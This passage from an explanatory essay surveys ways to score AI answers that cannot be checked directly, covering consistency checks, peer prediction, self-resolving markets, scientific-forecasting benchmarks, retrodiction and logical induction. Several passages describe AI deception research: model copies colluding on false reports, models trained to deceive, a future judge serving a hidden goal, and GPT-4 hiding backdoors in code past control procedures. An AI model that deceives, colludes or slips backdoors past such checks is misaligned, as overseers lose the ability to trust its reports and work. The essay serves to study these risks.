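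Scoring an answer by a future system's verdict works only if a reward that comes years later can affect the present model's answers. Such a reward would have no effect on a model that weighs only the next few weeks. Recursive forecasting could bring the reward forward by having the model predict each month the answer it will give the next month. The last prediction would be scored against the future system's verdict, which is still an opinion.

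The larger difficulty is that people would have to trust the future judge on questions they still could not check. If developers had trained it on text written by today's models, or on the approval of raters who share today's mistakes, it could inherit an error and then confirm it. A judge that pursued a goal other than the truth would be worse, because a present model that could predict its verdicts would be rewarded for serving that goal.

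Developers can measure some of this now with models of different ages. An older model could answer questions about events that have not yet happened, and a newer one could grade the answers before the outcomes are known. The outcomes would later show whether the newer model had given higher grades to the more accurate answers, and whether it had graded too leniently when it shared the older model's mistakes. If newer models reliably did well on this test, developers would have some reason to let them grade answers to questions without outcomes, though this would depend on the kind of transfer discussed earlier.

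### Catching contradictions

Developers can immediately detect answers that contradict one another. Suppose a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election. A trader could sell the model two contracts for 0.60 each, one that pays 1 if the first candidate wins and one that pays 1 if the second wins. The trader would collect 1.20 and pay out at most 1, for a guaranteed profit of at least 0.20.

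*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a score. The score is the profit that a trader could guarantee against an automated market that starts at the model's probabilities and changes its prices as people trade. Because the prices move against the trader, the guaranteed profit in the election example falls from 0.20 to about 0.04.

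Their measure gives more weight to contradictions near 0% and 100%. If a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%, the probabilities add up to 110%, and the guaranteed profit is about 0.01. If it gives them 89% and 1%, the total is 90%, also ten points off, but the profit is nearly six times as large, because giving something a 1% chance when it might be 11% is a bigger mistake than confusing 40% with 50%.

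Paleka and colleagues applied ten kinds of consistency check to about a dozen forecasters, some of which used the same language model with different instructions. They compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score on resolved questions. The table gives the correlations for three of the checks and for all ten together. Each cell shows the range across two ways of measuring inconsistency. A correlation of 1 would mean inconsistency predicted inaccuracy perfectly.

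| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of A times the chance of B given A equals the chance of both | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 to 0.67 | −0.36 to −0.13 |
| "A or B" is at least as likely as either one | 0.14 to 0.24 | −0.31 to −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 to 0.85 | 0.49 to 0.66 |

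The check on conditional probabilities did well in all four comparisons, perhaps partly because it is one of the checks that a forecaster who always answers 50% will fail. The simpler checks were unreliable, and on the news questions, forecasters that contradicted themselves more about opposites tended to be slightly more accurate.

Part of these correlations must come from general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Errors on a standard test of academic knowledge also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 on the first set of questions and 0.38 on the second. The combined consistency score correlated more strongly with the Brier score on both sets, but a dozen related forecasters are too few to say by how much.

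A more direct test is to make a forecaster consistent and see whether it becomes more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked a model several related questions and adjusted its probabilities to remove contradictions. The system became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably improve on other checks or forecast more accurately. Consistency therefore seems to be a useful sign of a good forecaster when nobody is optimising for it, but a poor training target by itself.

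### Why a coherent view can be false

Logic restricts how beliefs fit together and leaves open which beliefs are true. Suppose a drug that removes the suspected protein has an 80% chance of helping patients if the protein is a main cause of Alzheimer's disease, and a 10% chance if it is not. A model that is 90% sure of the protein theory should give the drug a 73% chance of helping:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

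A model that gives the theory only a 30% chance should give the drug 31%. Both models are consistent, and no trader could profit from either without knowing something about the disease.

Trial results can distinguish the models. If drugs of this kind help patients about 31% of the time, the first model will score poorly on the trial questions. Once it corrects those forecasts, it has to change something else to remain consistent, and lowering its confidence in the theory to 30% would be enough. In this way, consistency checks can carry information from a question that resolves to one that does not.

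But the model could also restore consistency by keeping its 90% confidence in the theory and lowering its estimate of how often such a drug works if the theory is true. If the drug has a 33% chance of working when the protein is a main cause and a 13% chance when it is not, its overall chance is again 31%. The trials are then no evidence against the theory, because the lower estimate implies that the drugs are weak. Scientists defend favoured theories in the same way, and sometimes they are right to. To limit such adjustments, developers would need further questions with observable outcomes, such as whether the drug removes the protein. The weighing question has fewer links to observable events, so a much wider range of answers to it would be consistent.

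### Paying people for answers that nobody can check

Economists have studied a similar problem with people. The simplest solution is to reward two people for giving the same answer, but this favours common knowledge over what only one person knows. In Lehmann's example, a person recognises the animal in a picture as an Iberian lynx, but it is safer to write "lynx" if the reward depends on matching a stranger's label.

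The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Each person gives an answer and estimates what share of the others will give each answer. Suppose 100 doctors say whether they think the protein is a main cause of Alzheimer's disease. Forty say no, but the doctors' typical prediction was 25%. Each doctor who said no gets ln(40/25), or about 0.47, and each doctor who said yes gets ln(60/75), or about −0.22. The doctors also get a score for how well they predicted their colleagues' answers.

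This favours honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. A doctor who privately doubts the theory has some reason to think that doubt is widespread, and so should expect "no" to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than the average colleague predicts. The argument assumes that there are many respondents, that they would all have held the same beliefs before seeing their own evidence, and that the others answer honestly.

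Lehmann finds the evidence for such methods sparse and weak. Most experiments on the truth serum did not explain the scoring and only told people that honesty would pay best. That statement can be very effective. In one experiment, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when nothing depended on the answer, but gave only 44% when the donation was real. People who had been told that honesty paid best said they would donate 47%. This result shows how people behave when they trust the experimenter, and a model that could work out the scoring itself might behave differently.

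When people learn how the rewards work, they may exploit them. In a repeated game that used a related scheme called peer prediction, participants quickly coordinated on false reports that paid better than true ones. A group that received a flat fee was more truthful. Lehmann points out that the game favoured the flat fee, because coordination was unusually easy and telling the truth took no effort.

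### Predicting a panel or the last forecaster

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If each team expects the other to work carefully, the best way to predict the other team's forecast is usually to work out the answer to the question.

They also give an example of how this could go wrong. Three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they agree. They could all say 0 without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. No forecaster gains by changing their answer alone, so any of these answers could persist. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, the other two have to do it as well to win.

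Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people, who answered ten questions about matters such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases in June 2021. One group expected to be scored against the outcomes, another expected to be scored on how close their forecasts came to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third expected no scores. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the groups' medians were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34. The first two were statistically indistinguishable, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each person's forecast, the group expecting to be scored against outcomes did significantly better than the group expecting to be scored against the panel.

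The result is encouraging, but Lehmann notes that participants had good reason to think the superforecasters knew more than they did. The superforecasters were also competing for prizes based on the outcomes, so the outcomes still affected the scores indirectly. In a second study, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect US deaths from Covid-19. The teams largely agreed, but nobody could observe what would have happened under each policy, so agreement was the only result available. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using the method for long-range risks too.

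Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the panel with whoever happens to forecast last. Forecasters arrive one at a time and see all the earlier forecasts. After each one, the market has a small, fixed chance of closing. Once it closes, the last few forecasters get a flat fee, and each of the others gets a payment that depends on whether they moved the forecast towards the final one. If the final probability is f, and a forecaster changed the market's probability from p to q, the payment is

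f ln(q/p) + (1 − f) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose a forecaster moves the probability that a policy works from 50% to 60%. The forecaster earns about 0.06 if the final forecast is 70% and loses about 0.10 if it is 30%.

The final forecaster knows more than the earlier ones because they have seen the earlier forecasts and also have private information. Anyone far enough from the end should expect the final forecast to match their current belief on average, for the same reason that an honest forecaster in August expects no particular change by September. The last few people are paid a flat fee because somebody just before the end could sway the final forecast with an exaggerated report.

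Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting if the others are honest. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, care only about their average payment, and start from the same beliefs. It also assumes that each has information that is neither negligible nor conclusive, and that is independent of everyone else's given the truth. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves the forecast and the payments are zero, so forecasters earn more by being honest than by colluding in this way. The paper leaves experiments to future work.

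Choice-matching pairs a question that nobody can check with one that will resolve. Part of each person's reward depends on how accurately others who gave the same answer to the first question predict the second. In Lehmann's example, people predict how much of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 and also whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. Someone sceptical about fusion expects other sceptics to make more accurate 2030 forecasts, so they do best by giving the sceptical answer about 2100. The method works only if people think that the answers to the two questions are related. When researchers in Warsaw paired a question about paying for solar panels with one about paying for reforestation, only 54% of the people they surveyed expected support for one to go with support for the other.

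### When every respondent is the same model

A developer can easily ask a thousand copies of one model the same question. The copies meet the assumption of shared starting beliefs better than people do, but they fail the assumption of independent information. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, then by the formula used earlier for correlated outcomes, a thousand answers carry as much information as about 1.1 independent ones. In a self-resolving market, a copy that has read the same studies as its predecessors has no new information to add, so it earns nothing by being honest.

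Copies of one model can also coordinate without communicating, because each can predict the others' answers from its own. Srinivasan and colleagues mention an equilibrium in which everyone swaps yes and no, so that a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% reports 30%. They consider this implausible, and among human strangers it probably is. Copies could more easily settle on a similar policy, such as treating evidence against an official guideline as support for it.

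Giving each copy different studies would restore some independence. Scoring the copies against one another could then reward each for reporting what its own studies suggest. But this scoring would not correct a mistake in how they all read studies. If the other copies trust small trials too much, the final forecast will contain that error, and a copy that avoids it will lose reward. Using models from several companies would help to the extent that their mistakes differ, but these models learn from much of the same text.

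Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested peer scoring on language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. A small "expert" model estimates how likely one model is to give a particular answer, then reads a second model's answer and estimates again. The second model's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new estimate to the old one. If the estimate rises from 40% to 60%, the score is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. They prove that honesty is an equilibrium if the models share starting beliefs, and an approximate equilibrium if they don't but the pool of models is large and varied enough.

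In one experiment, the respondents were four copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Peer scoring restored most of the truthfulness that a model had lost when researchers trained it to deceive, even though the expert model was about 60 times smaller. A language model asked to judge answers directly did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer scoring became more resistant to deception as the gap in size grew.

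So peer scoring can work on copies of a model, at least for recovering truths the model had already learned. The researchers could measure the improvement because they knew the right answers to their questions. The experiment does not show that the method would expose a false belief shared by every respondent. A model that sincerely reports such a belief is honest by the definitions used here, and peer scoring is designed to reward sincere reports.

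Each of the four methods ties the score to something different, and this determines which mistakes it will miss.

| Method | What it anchors to | Can it score a question with no outcome? | How a wrong answer can score well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive forecasting | The world, through the last step | No | The later forecasts contain the same mistake, until the outcome arrives |
| Randomly audited judgement | A future judge | Yes, if a judge can reach a verdict | The judge would make the same mistake |
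| Consistency checks | Logic | Yes | The model's other answers fit the mistake |
| Scoring against other answers | Peers | Yes | The peers make the same mistake |

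## How far can it help with open problems in science and mathematics?

A scientific theory is rarely settled on a particular day, but most theories imply events whose outcomes are. To use forecasts on an open scientific question, researchers can break it into smaller questions about trials, measurements and repeated experiments, then use the results to judge the theory.

### Splitting a dispute into questions that resolve

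Suppose a forecaster assigns a 50% probability to the theory that a certain protein is a main cause of Alzheimer's disease. The table lists three events relevant to this theory, with invented probabilities.

| Event | Chance if the protein is a main cause | Chance if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| A drug that removes the protein slows memory loss in its next large trial | 60% | 15% |
| People who inherit low levels of the protein turn out to get the disease less often | 80% | 30% |
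| Other laboratories repeat an experiment in which the protein damaged the memory of mice, and get the same result | 70% | 50% |

Each event that happens multiplies the odds on the theory by the ratio of the event's chance if the theory is true to its chance if the theory is false. Suppose the three events are independent given whether the theory is true. If all three happen, the odds go from even to 4 × 2.7 × 1.4, or about 15 to 1, which is a probability of 94%. If the trial fails but the other two events happen, the probability is 64%.

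This makes a vague dispute more definite, but less of it can be checked against outcomes than it seems. Before the trial, the forecaster should give the drug a 37.5% chance, halfway between 60% and 15%, and that forecast can be scored against the trial result. The 60% and the 15% can never be scored separately, because both are conditional forecasts and the condition is the theory in dispute, but the verdict on the theory depends on the ratio between them.

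After a failed trial, a defender of the theory can protect it by lowering the 60%, perhaps arguing that the patients received the drug too late. To discourage convenient revisions, both sides can write down their columns before any results arrive.

Turning the question into forecasts also drops the words "main cause". If the protein starts the disease but something else keeps it going, the trial might fail while the study of inheritance succeeds. Two forecasters could then get every question right and still disagree about whether to call the protein the main cause. A drug company might not care, but someone who wants to understand the disease would still have to argue about what the results mean.

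### Predicting the results of experiments

The approach is useful only if models can predict the pieces. In BrainBench, an early test from 2024, models and 171 neuroscientists saw two versions of a study's abstract, one real and one with altered results, and picked the one they thought was real. On average, the models were right 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. But picking between two finished abstracts is easier than stating a result in advance, and the real abstract may be easier to spot just because it reads more naturally.

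Later studies ask models to predict an experiment's results from its plan. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that researchers had registered for studies of economic interventions and asked how large each effect would be. The results all became public after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and the models could not search the web. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, equivalent to less than one point on an IQ scale.

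Many of these effects were small, so a forecaster could do fairly well by always predicting zero. That would give an average squared error of 0.040, and predicting the average effect in the other papers would give 0.035. Astra's error was 0.021. Some of that error is noise in the experiments. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract this noise, Astra's error was 0.015, less than half that of either simple rule. The models' 80% ranges contained the result about 80% of the time.

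To check for leakage, Vivalt asked the models to flag any result they remembered. They flagged none in these papers, but flagged some in papers that Vivalt had already excluded because their findings were public earlier. Vivalt's study has no human forecasters for comparison, but an older study, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, does. In it, GPT-4 simulated how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, and its predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The predictions remained strongly correlated with the real effects in studies unpublished at the model's cutoff, but they overestimated their size.

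Vivalt concludes that economics research whose results a model can forecast so well may not be ambitious enough. Such a forecasting record is also limited evidence about open problems, because a model can do well on experiments that mostly turn out as expected and still miss the surprising ones, which change theories most.

Results in the natural sciences look much worse, although the tests used older models. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) posed questions about 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Models answered 14% to 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. But the experts knew which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on experiments they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models stayed near 20% however confident they were. A scientist deciding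 which experiments to skip would therefore get more help from the experts.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances into questions. GPT-5.4 picked the method behind an advance from four options 79% of the time. When asked whether a specific advance would appear by a given date, it was right only 49% of the time, while answering "no" to everything would have scored 57%. It also dated the advances 9.5 months too late on average.

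The last two figures are weaker evidence of poor foresight than they seem. GPT-5.4 did hardly better (50%) on advances from before its knowledge cutoff, so not knowing the future can't be the main reason for its score. The yes-or-no questions mix real findings with altered versions, and many are very specific. In one example, the model answered "no" because such an exact finding was unlikely to appear by the deadline. That view is sensible, but it produces wrong answers on the questions that describe real findings. The date questions have a similar problem, because Wu and colleagues asked only about advances that had happened by March 2026. A forecaster who rightly gave some chance to later dates would therefore predict dates that were too late on average.

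An earlier section described a model that learned to predict which of two AI research ideas would work better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared it with specialists on 45 pairs of ideas about language models. The model was right on 64.4% of the pairs, while groups of five specialists, voting on each pair, were right on 48.9%. With 45 pairs, the margin of error is about 14 points either way. The model also scored 63.6% on ideas from unpublished projects, which it could not have read about, but there were only 35 of those ideas.

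The model reached the 77% accuracy mentioned earlier by training on outcomes alone. The same base model, GPT-4.1, reached only 48% when trained on its own written arguments, filtered to keep only those that had reached the right answer. So outcomes taught the model to judge ideas, but not to give reasons that a person could check or apply elsewhere. Wen and colleagues suspect that the arguments were poor because the untrained model was close to guessing, and a stronger model might do better.

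Replications suit this kind of test because the original claim is already public but the replication's result does not yet exist. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes two main ways to predict these results: pooling human forecasts and training models on features of the published studies. One such model estimated the chance of replication for more than 14,000 psychology articles. Shulman says in his 80,000 Hours interview that only about half of the studies in leading journals may replicate, so knowing the base rate would help little in predicting whether a particular study will.

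### Could a model of 1900 have foreseen quantum mechanics?

Shulman also proposed a much harder test, asking whether you could forecast quantum mechanics from all the data of 1900. If certain rules of reasoning work on ordinary questions, developers could check whether the same rules would have led from the evidence of the time to the great discoveries that followed. Asking a model to "predict" something that has already happened, using only earlier evidence, is called retrodiction.

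The easy way to test a modern model on questions that have already been resolved is to tell it to ignore what it knows. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by telling nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. Without the instruction, the models did much better on questions whose answers were in their training data than on later ones. The instruction removed only 48% of that advantage. The remaining gap does not seem to be due to the later questions being harder. On questions from the last three months of 2024, a DeepSeek model trained on data from that period had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, with an earlier cutoff, scored 0.204. On questions whose answers neither model could have seen, they scored about the same.

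Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed this, because more than 98% of the reasoning that Li and colleagues audited did not refer to later events. The reasoning-focused models wrote the cleanest arguments and had the largest unexplained advantage.

A stricter method is to train a model from scratch on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English books, newspapers, patents and journals from before 1931. They measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise increased after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that text from after its model's cutoff was 30% more surprising to the model than earlier text, but the increase was 42% for an ordinary Llama model with a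 2023 cutoff. Unfamiliar names and turns of phrase also raise this measure, so it is a poor guide to how well a model anticipates events.

The few attempts at rediscovery have mostly failed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it usually imitated the language of old physics without making sense of the evidence.

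Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that this failure is built in. Einstein had very little data that called for general relativity, so he could not have found it by generalising from observations. He could not have deduced it either, because the deduction would have had to start from the theory's own axioms. He needed a third kind of inference, abduction, which invents an explanation, and Zahavy thinks language models lack a mechanism for it. This argument rests on one historical case and goes further than the evidence. In May 2026, an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Zhang reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan saw real conceptual progress in the refutation, although the AI combined ideas that were already in the literature.

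The experiments so far can't settle this, because the dated models are weak and the models strong enough for the test have already learned the answers. The talkie model performs worse than a modern model of the same design, and much of its training text came from error-filled scans. In tests, training on such scans gave only 30% of the benefit of training on text transcribed by people. The model had to learn computer programming from a few examples, and it succeeded only at one-line programs and small changes to programs it had just been shown. If a model this weak failed to discover quantum mechanics, its lack of ability could explain the failure.

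Even the weak models contain information from after their intended cutoff dates. An early version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws, and the larger version has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Sources of such leaks include wrongly dated documents and later introductions and footnotes in old books. Levine and colleagues also found that modern AI tools for reading scans can insert modern facts into the text. A stray phrase about light quanta in a supposedly old textbook would be harder to notice than the name of a president, and a model's use of it might be mistaken for an original discovery.

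The experimenter's hindsight is harder to filter out. Asking a model trained on text up to 1900 whether light comes in packets gives it the difficult part of the idea. So does showing it the photoelectric effect without the hundreds of other puzzles of the time, most of which led nowhere. A fairer test would ask the model for the probability of each proposed discovery, and would include many that contemporaries thought likely but that never came.

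There have also been too few scientific revolutions to compare sets of reasoning rules reliably. Suppose a dated model could attempt 12, and one set of rules leads it to six of them while another leads it to three. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.40, so twice as many successes would be weak evidence that the first set was better. The 12 would not be independent either, since relativity and quantum mechanics grew partly out of the same puzzles about light. Levine and colleagues also suggest smaller targets, including the helicopter patent of 1935 and the xerography patent of 1942. There are thousands of patents, which would allow much better statistics, but predicting them would take less foresight than predicting a revolution.

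### Conjectures as forecasting questions

Mathematics avoids most of these problems. A conjecture is a precise statement, a forecast cannot affect its truth, and a proof can settle it. A proof-checking program such as Lean can then verify every step without relying on anyone's judgement.

Two proofs from 2026 show how such questions resolve. On 8 September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The problem is one of the seven Millennium Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each in 2000. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Ten weeks later, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof, written with extensive help from AI, that this can happen with no outside force. Terence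 Tao describes their proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

A carelessly worded question about whether the equations "blow up" could have resolved on either date. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement is the one they meant. The gap between the formal statement and the intended question is still much smaller than the gap between a trial result and the cause of a disease.

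A forecaster can predict whether a conjecture is true, which never changes, or whether somebody will prove it by a given date, which depends on mathematicians, computers and money. Only the first kind of forecast is evidence of mathematical judgement. In early 2026, a forecaster might reasonably have given the Riemann hypothesis a 95% chance of being true and a 2% chance of being proved that year. It was proved in November, so the first forecast would have scored very well and the second very badly.

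The best-documented forecast about the 2026 proofs is of the second kind. Alexander reports that in the summer, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. Their Brier score was 0.90, where 1 is the worst possible. The record up to then gave little reason to forecast a much higher chance, since human mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in about 26 years, which suggests a chance of roughly 4% a year. But the forecasters had to judge whether that human record still applied.

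One such miss is compatible with good calibration, because events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. Alexander sees it as part of a pattern of forecasters underestimating AI progress every year, although he says some experts see no special problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports more mixed results. For FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For a test of computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. For Cybench, a cybersecurity test, forecasters were 20 points too low.

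These results suggest that people can often extend a trend in benchmark scores but have more trouble predicting when steady improvement will produce something unprecedented. A system trained mostly on ordinary questions could develop the same weakness, because forecasts close to the base rate tend to score well on such questions.

Training a model on settled conjectures can bias its judgments of truth, because true and false conjectures may be settled at different rates. Suppose that 90 of 100 conjectures are true, and that over a decade mathematicians prove 10% of the true ones and refute half of the false ones, perhaps because a single counterexample is enough. A model trained on the resulting nine proofs and five refutations would learn that 36% of conjectures are false, when the real figure is 10%. Its scores on settled conjectures do not show how good it is on the ones that stay open.

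Developers could reduce this bias by generating many new statements and giving a proof-searching AI the same effort on each. A model would first assign each statement a probability using only a few seconds of computing, and the longer search would then resolve as many as it could. Nobody has proved or disproved these statements before, so the answers can't leak. The statements left unresolved would still tend to be harder, and most machine-generated statements would have little in common with the problems mathematicians care about.

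### What logical induction guarantees

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so the reasoner gives each theorem a probability of 100% from the start. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a reasoner that lacks this knowledge but still assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anybody has proved or refuted them.

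The reasoner works like a market. Each day, a theorem-proving program adds to a list of proved statements. The reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for each statement, and a share in a statement is worth 1 if the statement is true. Every strategy that a reasonably fast program can carry out is a trader. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares under every way of labelling the statements true or false that fits what the program has proved so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some limit while its possible gains grow without end. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no trader can exploit.

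Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists by building one. Their algorithm works through a list of all the traders, gives each a limited budget, and every day finds prices at which the traders' combined bets could make almost no profit.

The inductor's prices are guaranteed to approach 1 for every provable statement and 0 for every refutable one over time. Prices can also become accurate before proofs are found. If a fast program can produce an endless list of provable statements, the price of each statement on the day it appears approaches 1 as the list goes on, even if the proofs take far longer to find. Otherwise, a trader who noticed the pattern could keep buying the statements cheaply. When there is no pattern that traders can use, prices approach the frequency with which similar statements have turned out to be true. For example, if no fast strategy can predict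 certain very distant digits of π, the inductor comes to give each of them about a 10% chance of being a 7.

This is a precise version of learning from resolved questions and applying the lesson to the next question before its answer arrives. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, so there is no date by which the algorithm must assign a sensible probability to the Riemann hypothesis. The algorithm is also far too slow to use.

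The guarantees for logical inductors also put few limits on the prices of statements that never get decided. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is a famous example. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute it. A logical inductor working from those axioms settles on some price strictly between 0 and 1, and its prices for the hypothesis and its opposite add up to 1 in the limit. One inductor could settle on 30% and another on 70%, and no trader could exploit either, because bets on the hypothesis never pay off.

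### Theories that predict the same things

This limit also applies in science. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about the world. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. In David Bohm's interpretation, there is only one world, and a wave guides its particles, which always have definite positions. In their standard forms, both interpretations give the same probability for every result anyone could record.

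Two forecasters who believed different ones of these would therefore give the same forecasts and get the same scores, however many experiments physicists ran. In a table like the Alzheimer's one, their two columns would be identical, so every ratio would be 1 and the odds would never change. Philosophers call this underdetermination of theory by evidence. Experiments can test some other proposals that change the predictions slightly, such as theories in which the quantum wave collapses by itself.

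In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen bases a philosophy of science on the difference between a true theory and an empirically adequate one. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is correct, in the past, present and future. To be true, it must also be right about what nobody can observe. Van Fraassen holds that science aims only at empirical adequacy, and that a scientist can accept a theory and work with it without believing what it says about unobservable things. On this view, a perfect forecasting record would be evidence that a system's theories fit what people can observe, but it would not be a reason to believe what they say about things nobody can observe.

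A model can predict orbits well without learning the law that governs them. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* describes how researchers trained a model to predict the motion of planets, then tested whether it had learned the underlying principles. According to Zhang, it had not found Newton's law of gravity, and instead produced a different wrong law for each planetary system. Unlike the interpretations of quantum mechanics, at least some of these laws would be ruled out by further observation, because a law that fits one system fails on the next.

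Scientific realists, who think successful theories are at least roughly true, reply that good predictions would otherwise be a miracle. They put most weight on novel predictions, which concern facts not used to build the theory. In 1818, Augustin Fresnel proposed that light is a wave. Siméon Poisson, who doubted it, worked out that the theory implied a bright spot in the centre of a round object's shadow, which seemed absurd. François Arago tested this and found the spot.

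The reply favours forecasting to some extent, because a forecast locked before the event cannot have been fitted to the result. Van Fraassen answers that the success of theories needs no miracle, since scientists discard the ones that fail. That explains why surviving theories have good records, but it explains less well why they go on to predict new kinds of fact correctly. Fresnel's case also supports the sceptics, because he thought light was a wave in a material called the ether, which does not exist. A common compromise is that he was right about the mathematical structure of light but wrong about what it was made of.

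A novel prediction can support a theory only if somebody knows which theory produced it. When a model gives a probability that a drug trial will succeed, it usually gives no theory, or one it may have written afterwards. Developers could ask the model to state its theory of the disease first, give only that statement to a second model, and score the second model's forecasts. Good scores would be evidence for the stated theory, which a scientist could read, provided the second model did worse without the statement or with a rival one.

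The compromise about Fresnel does not help with quantum mechanics, because the rival interpretations share the mathematics used to make predictions. If a system with an excellent record in physics gave the many-worlds interpretation an 80% chance, that number would have to come from something other than experimental results, such as a preference for simpler theories or the opinions in its training text.

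## Could it give trustworthy answers in philosophy?

Most philosophical questions are like the choice between interpretations of quantum mechanics in that no result anyone could record would settle them. Shulman thinks his plan to test rules of reasoning on checkable questions could still help with them.

### From written rules to abstract questions

The plan Shulman set out in the 2024 80,000 Hours interview starts with epistemic rules, which are instructions in ordinary language about how to reason. Some come from logic, such as modus ponens (if A implies B, and A is true, then B is true). Others guard against bias. One is to ask whether an argument would still seem good if it favoured the other political side. Another is to write down hypotheses before looking at the data or, if it is too late for that, to analyse the data in every reasonable way and look at the whole spread of results.

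Developers then need AI systems that follow the rules. Shulman points to constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic in which a model picks which of two responses better follows a written principle, such as "an AI should not lie". People can judge whether a particular response follows a principle, and a second model can learn to make the same judgement about far more responses than people could read.

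Next, developers give different AI systems different rules, ask them questions with known answers, and compare the results. Scientists have already tried one such rule in their own research. Some journals offer Registered Reports, in which editors accept or reject a study based on its plan and promise to publish whatever the researchers find. Many ordinary studies fail to replicate, but Shulman says Registered Reports replicate roughly as often as their own statistics imply. If every journal adopted the rule, some researchers might start inventing data, which he thinks is now more than ten times rarer than the selective reporting the rule prevents.

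Shulman wants the winning set of rules to be as small and simple as possible. A petabyte of rules could list the answer to every test question and still be no help with new ones. When many sets compete, the winner may also have just been lucky. If 1,000 equally good sets are tested, and luck affects their scores independently, the best score will typically be about three standard errors above the average. Developers would therefore have to test the winner again on new questions.

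A short rule can still assume a conclusion. "Give every person's welfare equal weight" is only six words, but it settles a good deal of ethics. One way to catch such rules is to remove each rule in turn and see whether the forecasts get worse. If they don't, the test has given that rule no support, however well the full set scored.

Developers would also test the rules by rewarding an AI for getting them to accept a false conclusion without breaking any rule. Shulman compares this with an experiment in which Redwood Research had GPT-4 try to hide backdoors in computer programs. The researchers looked for procedures that would produce working code without letting a backdoor through, and they made some progress but did not stop every attempt. Ideally, the rules would be so demanding that even a superintelligent system could satisfy them only by telling the truth.

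It would take a lot of testing to show that deception rarely succeeds. Even if 300 attempts all failed, the true success rate could be about 1%. Developers also need to know the right answer to tell whether a deception succeeded, so they can run this test on questions about drug trials but not on how to weigh a cure against prevention.

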